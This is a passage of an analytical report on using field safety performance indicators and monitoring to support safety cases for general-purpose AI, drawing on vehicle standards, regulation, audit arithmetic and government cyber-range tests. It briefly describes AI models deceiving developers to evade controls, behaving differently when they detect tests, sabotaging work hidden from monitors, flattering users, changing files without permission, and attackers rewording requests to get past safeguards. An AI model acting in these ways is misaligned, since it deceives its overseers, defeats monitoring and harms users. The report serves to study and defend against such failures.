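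The KCI and the KRI can both serve as SPIs. The KCI tests the claim that the classifiers are good enough, while the KRI tests the claim that the model is too weak to need them. If the KRI crosses its threshold, the second claim fails and the safety case has to rely on the first. The SaferAI researchers also want a risk model that shows why meeting the KCI threshold keeps the risk acceptable, much as the voting formula for three sensors justifies the limit for one camera.

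The frameworks scored poorly, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score 54%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting the thresholds, and 21% for risk treatment, which includes monitoring results and comparing them with the thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so even a company with good indicators would have had difficulty justifying the limits it set for them.

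The researchers scored written commitments, and a company may monitor more or less than it promises. The scores also date from December 2025, before Anthropic replaced its policy and OpenAI began rewriting its own.

### The EU Code and US state laws

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act's duties are binding, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

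Companies that sign this chapter agree to monitor their models after release and collect information on whether the risks are still acceptable. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Like UL 4600, it lets companies choose their own thresholds.

A signatory must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the risks, and update the report if that justification has been materially undermined. In this respect the Code goes further than the UN's vehicle rules.

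For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on each one. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. But risk can rise while capabilities stay the same, for instance when criminals find a new use for an old model. OpenAI would then have to notice the change in use separately and treat it as a reason to update the report.

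Signatories must also report serious incidents. Under the Code, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They send further reports while they investigate.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include:

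- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or their theft, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

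New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

If a model hacks a website without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident appears to fall outside California's list, but it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. California's law, like the federal rules for vehicles, does not require the developer to identify which claim in its safety argument the incident disproved.

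The table compares present practice at the leading developers with the six parts of the UL 4600 loop.

| Part of the loop | Present practice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In part | Anthropic and DeepMind have published structured claims, but Barrett and colleagues found key terms and the scope of DeepMind's case poorly defined |
| Metric | In part | Companies score capabilities in tests, but publish misuse in use mainly as individual cases without exposure |
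| Threshold | Lacking for public use | Thresholds apply to capabilities, and OpenAI's automatic stop applies to training |
| Collection | Present | Companies monitor most uses, though Anthropic's classifiers missed contractors' conversations for eleven months |
| Response | In part | Companies have incident plans and have paused training, but seldom state in advance which measured value would lead to which action |
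| Revision | In part | Companies update their reports on a schedule and after major changes, but do not consistently trace an incident to the claim it disproves |

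## Could field indicators anchor the assurance of general-purpose AI?

Developers of general-purpose AI could set thresholds for what they already monitor in public use, but it is less clear how far a safety case could rely on the results. An indicator *anchors* a claim if it is the main reason to believe that the claim still holds after release. It *supplements* the claim if the main reason is other evidence, such as tests, and the indicator reveals only some of the ways the claim could fail.

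### The argument for transfer

The reason for having SPIs applies at least as strongly to general-purpose AI as to vehicles. A car maker knows that its cars will drive on roads, but a developer can't list what people will do with a general-purpose model, so the model's safety case probably contains more false assumptions.

The developer also has advantages that a car maker lacks. A fleet that drives 50 million km a month needs six months to cover 300 million km. A chat service that handles 100 million exchanges a day (each a request and the model's answer) reaches 300 million in three days, so even very rare failures soon happen. If the model runs on the developer's servers, every exchange passes through them. The developer can change the model or its safeguards for every user at once.

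Researchers have already proposed using SPIs for general-purpose AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Cârlan and colleagues on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. That earlier work links claims to live metrics and SPIs, so that developers keep updating the evidence as the model and its uses change.

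The loop can anchor a claim about a given harm only if six premises are true:

1. The safety case contains claims precise enough for a measurement to falsify.
2. The developer can see violations.
3. The developer can count exposure, although no operational design domain (ODD) limits how people use the model.
4. Measurable precursors predict the harm.
5. The harm builds up slowly enough for the developer to respond.
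6. Someone who can restrict or withdraw the model will do so.

### Two proposals for AI safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to AI safety cases that focus on the moment of release. In much of the work they review, the developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing dangerous. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is considered safe to fly because engineers reduced the danger at every stage of design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

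They want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. The developer would keep a hazard log, a running list of the ways the system could cause harm and what the company is doing about each. A "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Their sample argument covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and includes controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards.

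Feakins and colleagues also note that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They argue that this justification fails if the researchers adopt none of those industries' methods. The UL 4600 loop is one such method, so their argument supports using it for general-purpose AI. But the comparison with aircraft also counts against relying on the loop too heavily. A year without violations is an absence of bad outcomes, like a clean set of tests, and the developer still needs a reason to expect the controls to work.

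Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions based on it. Many studies argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Lee and colleagues propose templates that require the developer to state any comparison or threshold, the quality of the evidence, and what would trigger a re-evaluation. The 10% figure covers research up to August 2025, including some studies that aren't about AI, so it doesn't measure what companies do.

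The two papers disagree about how much of traditional practice still applies to AI. Lee and colleagues think its logic is insufficient on its own, because developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Feakins and colleagues think the novelty of AI is no reason to set the older methods aside, although they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for it. Both want the safety case to keep changing after release.

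### Claims that a measurement could falsify

Many claims about AI are too broad for an SPI. Feakins and colleagues cite an influential definition of catastrophic harm as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If the claim is that a model will not cause such harm, an SPI can show it to be false only after the catastrophe. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when its damage reaches that level.

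Another problem with narrower claims about harmful answers is that people disagree about what is harmful. An explanation of how a piece of malware works can help an attacker or a defender. If two trained reviewers disagree about 5% of exchanges, it is hard to tell whether a system meets a 1% limit on harmful answers.

A developer can avoid much of this by making claims about its controls. Lee and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a system might be unable to do something. One is an external control, as in their example of a system that "cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints". A single connection falsifies that claim, and network logs can record the connection. The other is a property of the model itself, such as a lack of knowledge or a trained tendency to refuse. A single success also falsifies a claim about such a property, but ordinary use hardly tests it because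 most people never ask the model to do the thing in question.

This premise therefore holds for many controls, but it holds for broad claims about harm only if the developer can divide them into parts it can measure. Someone must then argue that those parts together cover the original claim.

### Violations that the developer can see

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information for monitoring after release: how companies integrate and use a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and other effects follow. A developer can directly see only part of this information. For example, if someone asks a model to write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, the exchange looks the same whether the sender is a supplier or a fraudster. The victim or the victim's bank has the information needed to tell them apart.

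Developers of open-weight models may get no field data at all. Anyone can download the published weights and run the model on their own computers, and the developer receives no logs.

Such models contributed to the rise in attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in November 2026 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Attackers were combining software originally designed for testing a company's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a hosted model without permission.

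If attackers use an open model, its developer's SPI for misuse could show zero violations throughout the autumn even while the model was being misused. If they go through a reseller, the hosted model's developer still handles the exchanges but may attribute them to the wrong customer, so it can't easily tell whether 1,000 suspicious requests came from one attacker or from 1,000 curious people.

Outsiders can supply some of the missing data, as Austin's school district did with its bus cameras. Those cameras showed which company's car had passed the bus, but an attack seldom reveals which model the attacker used, so the NCSC's observation does not refute a claim about any particular model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes research on embedding patterns in a model's output to make the output traceable, and calls for more work on how to balance traceability with privacy.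 Someone who controls a model's weights may also be able to remove such a pattern.

Privacy limits monitoring of hosted models too. People discuss illnesses and legal trouble with chatbots, so an auditor who reads a random sample of conversations will see some of this. A developer can have software remove names first, or have a model read the conversations and report only totals. If some customers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping their conversations, a random audit of the rest can't support a claim about all users.

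One clear advantage of field data is that they can reveal misbehaviour that a model avoids when it detects a test. Testers cannot easily rule out that a model does this. Suppose a model misuses its access in one agent task out of 100,000, but never when it recognises a test. Testers would find nothing, while a service that runs a million tasks a day would have about ten cases a day that its monitors could catch. Monitors can catch these cases only if the misuse leaves a visible trace, and a model that hides its behaviour from testers might also hide it from monitors.

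### Exposure without a bounded domain

Kilometres are an imperfect measure of a car's exposure, and exchanges are a much worse measure of a model's. One exchange may be a request for a cake recipe, and another may start an agent that works for a week. If the number of recipe requests doubles, the rate of harm per exchange falls even though nobody is safer.

The 2026 survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a similar limit for general-purpose robots. It treats self-driving cars as "an engineering reference, rather than a direct template", partly because general-purpose robots have to interpret open-ended instructions. According to the survey, any claim of trustworthiness applies only to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment.

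Developers can partly solve this problem by choosing a different measure of exposure for each claim. For an agent that might delete files without permission, they can count the occasions when it has permission to delete something. For a safeguard against misuse, they would ideally count attempts at misuse, but they don't know how many they have failed to recognise.

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can also restrict how the product is used. Lee and colleagues, who apply their method to a government system that evaluates tenders, give the example of a claim that a system is safe for summarising documents within approved business environments. Such a restriction is close to an ODD. But they also point out that the model's developer may update the model, which the company can't control. The company therefore needs to record the model version with every measurement and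 re-evaluate after any unexplained change.

### An audit of a misuse safeguard

The following example uses invented numbers for a hosted chat service with 100 million exchanges a day. Its safeguards should prevent the model from giving seriously harmful help.

- **Claim:** the model gives such help in no more than 3 in 10,000 exchanges.
- **Metric:** the number of misses, meaning exchanges in which the model gave such help, that auditors find.
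- **Exposure:** 10,000 exchanges that the developer selects at random each day.
- **Threshold:** no misses.

If the auditors find no misses, the result supports the claim at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for incident-free driving. But the result is also compatible with 30,000 misses a day, which is 3 in 10,000 of the 100 million daily exchanges.

A larger audit would give a lower limit, but to support a limit of 100 misses a day, the auditors would need to read 3 million exchanges without finding a miss. At two minutes each, the daily audit of 10,000 exchanges needs about 42 people working eight hours, and an audit of 3 million in one day would need 12,500. A second AI model could read every exchange at much lower cost, but the result would then depend on how many misses that model overlooks, and it might overlook the same ones as the safeguards.

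The developer could instead concentrate on suspicious exchanges. Suppose a classifier marks 100,000 exchanges a day as suspicious, and auditors find no misses in a random 10,000 of them. This limits the misses in that group to about 30 a day. The other 99.9 million exchanges still need their own audit, and if auditors find no misses in a random 10,000 of those, there could again be up to about 30,000 misses a day.

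The audit also provides little evidence about how well the safeguards work. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a day, or one in every 100,000 exchanges. The audit would contain 0.1 attempts on average, and none on 90% of days. The auditors would usually find no misses even if the safeguards let every attempt through.

The developer can measure the safeguards directly by sending them harmful test requests. If the safeguards block all of 3,000 such requests, this supports a miss rate of at most 0.1%, again at 95% confidence. With 1,000 real attempts a day, that would be at most one miss a day on average. The calculation assumes that real attempts resemble the test requests, but people who want to get past a safeguard have reason to make theirs different.

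Attackers can also keep trying. If each new wording of a request has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of at least one success. After the developer blocks that wording, other users will look for another. The rate at which a robotaxi's camera misses cyclists is more stable, because cyclists don't try to make the system fail. A better metric for the safeguard would be the share of determined attackers who ever succeed, but measuring it requires the developer to recognise the same person across accounts.

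The random audit is still useful for detecting large failures. If an update accidentally switches off a classifier and one exchange in 1,000 becomes a miss, the auditors will find about ten misses that day. They will be slow to detect smaller failures, because they read only one exchange in 10,000 and so find, on average, one miss in every 10,000. A developer might tolerate that for insults or bad legal advice, but not for instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon.

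### How quickly an inability claim can expire

Developers can argue that a model doesn't need strong safeguards because it can't do much harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests one ability that could cause harm by having models try to break into simulated networks called "cyber ranges".

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts but failed on a second range, Cooling Tower. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim that Mythos Preview couldn't complete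 Cooling Tower would have been out of date after about a month.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which supports a success rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

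The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what someone could do with the public version.

Turning off the safeguards is, however, the right way to test a claim that a model lacks an ability. If a safeguard in public use blocks every request to attack a network, the logs contain only refusals, whether or not the model could have carried out the attack. An SPI based on those logs could support a claim about the safeguard, but not one about the model's ability. AISI's tests revealed the new abilities, which monitoring of ordinary use probably could not have done.

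Tests can also make an inability claim look stronger than it is. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. At $50 of computing per attempt, the figure Thesis9 gives for GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, an attacker can make 20 attempts for $1,000 and has a 64% chance of at least one success. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt. The claim should therefore state the model version and the amount of computing, and a change in either can trigger re-evaluation.

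### Precursors of serious harm

AISI's tests showed a rapid rise in ability from April, and the NCSC observed a rise in attacks from September. This sequence doesn't confirm that the test results are a leading indicator of harm. According to Martin, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Attackers who use cheap open models against badly maintained systems don't need the ability to break into Zero Energy.

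The number of newly discovered vulnerabilities is another possible precursor. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a rise in attacks that had begun in September. A regulator relying on field data would have waited at least until that announcement, and could not have known from patch counts alone how much harm to expect. Patches also remove vulnerabilities, so a high count may partly reflect good defence.

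The gap is wider for catastrophes. No developer has data from a series of AI-assisted pandemics to calibrate a count of suspicious biology questions. Data on common misuse may not help either. A developer that halves the amount of spam its model writes has probably learned little about the risk of weapons misuse, just as BP learned little about the risk of explosions from its injury rate.

Leveson's assumption-based indicators, such as a count of exchanges that no classifier screened, do not require such calibration. They are the most promising leading indicators for severe harm because the developer can justify them by argument. But this count can be zero even when a classifier has screened a harmful exchange and failed to flag it.

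### Time to respond

The UL 4600 feedback loop works best when the first violation does little damage and the company can prevent later ones. Suppose a new jailbreak of the audited chat service causes 200 minor harms a day and the developer takes three days to find and fix it. The jailbreak would cause 600 minor harms in that time, which is bad but limited.

If a single event is catastrophic, field feedback comes too late to prevent the harm. It can come too late even for an attack on one company. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a similar attack could start after one daily audit and end well before the next. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that monitoring and human intervention give limited protection when operators notice a deviation too late.

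Developers of hosted models can respond faster by automating part of the response. A classifier can stop an answer as the model writes it, and a monitor can cut off an agent's tools after a suspicious command. SPIs can then measure how often these safeguards work. Preventing harm now depends on the safeguards rather than the slower feedback loop, so the safety case needs strong evidence before release that they work.

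Feakins and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is deciding how much evidence is enough. Risk assessments multiply the probability of harm by its severity, and the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, however small its probability. They point to the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a risk owner stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer can use this principle to decide when to stop adding protection, but it doesn't make a catastrophe easier to detect in time.

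### Someone able and willing to act

Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easier than recalling a fleet, because the developer controls the servers. The obstacle is more likely to be the cost, since a popular model earns a lot of money and a sudden withdrawal would break products that other companies have built on it. Roboticists have a comparable problem. The embodied-intelligence survey notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

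A developer can reduce this cost by preparing smaller restrictions, such as turning off one tool, limiting a risky ability to verified customers, or returning to the previous model version. Before release, the developer would attach a restriction to each SPI and name in the hazard log the risk owner with the authority to order it. A meta-SPI could then measure how often a violation led to the agreed restriction. None of this compels a company to act, and a company can change such a commitment when competition makes it expensive, as Anthropic did when it dropped its automatic pause. A regulator that received the measurements and had the power to impose restrictions would be a stronger safeguard.

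Nobody can restrict or withdraw every copy of an open-weight model. The developer can stop offering the download and decide not to publish the next model, but existing copies will keep working. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a closed model, so Lee and colleagues include the claim that nobody will steal the weights in their example of an argument based on controls. An open-weight developer can't use that argument. It needs something closer to their other example, which claims that the model cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The developer has to support that claim before release.

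The people under attack then have to respond. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In April, AISI had recommended regular security updates, strong access controls and thorough logging. These measures can work, especially since the autumn's attackers used familiar weaknesses. But the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In these cases, field data can improve the defence of a hospital or a bank without supporting the developer's claim that its model is safe.

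### Which harms the loop could anchor

The premises are most likely to all hold when a harm is frequent enough to be counted, observable by someone who can act on it, and recoverable, meaning that the damage from the first cases is small or reversible. The table applies these conditions to six kinds of harm. Its judgements assume a competent developer, and those about observation would change with better monitoring.

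| Harm | Frequent | Observable by the developer | Recoverable | Role of field indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive flattery by a hosted chatbot | Yes | Yes, through audits | Mostly | Anchor |
| An agent changing files without permission | Probably | Yes, in tool logs | Yes, with backups | Anchor |
| Fraud with a hosted model's help | Yes | Partly, since victims have much of the evidence | Partly | Anchor for some controls, otherwise supplement |
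| Cyberattacks with open-weight models | Yes | No | Often not | Supplement |
| Help with a biological weapon | No | Perhaps | No | Supplement |
| A model sabotaging work and hiding it from monitors | Unknown | No | Perhaps not | Supplement |

Excessive flattery, or sycophancy, is a good candidate for a field indicator. Feakins and colleagues mention it as a harm that some AI safety cases leave out because it isn't catastrophic. If a developer claims that its model endorses no more than 2% of users' false statements, auditors could find 10,000 exchanges in which a user makes one and count the endorsements. At a rate of 2%, they would expect 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. An update that raised the rate to 3% would produce about 300, and the developer could reverse the update the next day. Some users might already have acted on bad advice by then, so a claim about advice in a medical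 emergency would need stricter evidence before release.

For the harms where the feedback loop can play only a supplementary role, most of the support for assurance has to come from other sources. A developer could test each new checkpoint with its safeguards off, have skilled people attack the safeguards, and secure the weights against theft. It would repeat the tests when the model, its tools or the available computing power changed, without waiting for a violation in the field.

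Field indicators are still useful here because an SPI can refute a claim more easily than it can support one. If auditors found one exchange in which the model gave someone real help towards a biological weapon, the claim that the safeguards prevent such help would be false, and the developer should restrict the model at once. If they found none in a year, the developer would know little more about that claim than it did at release.
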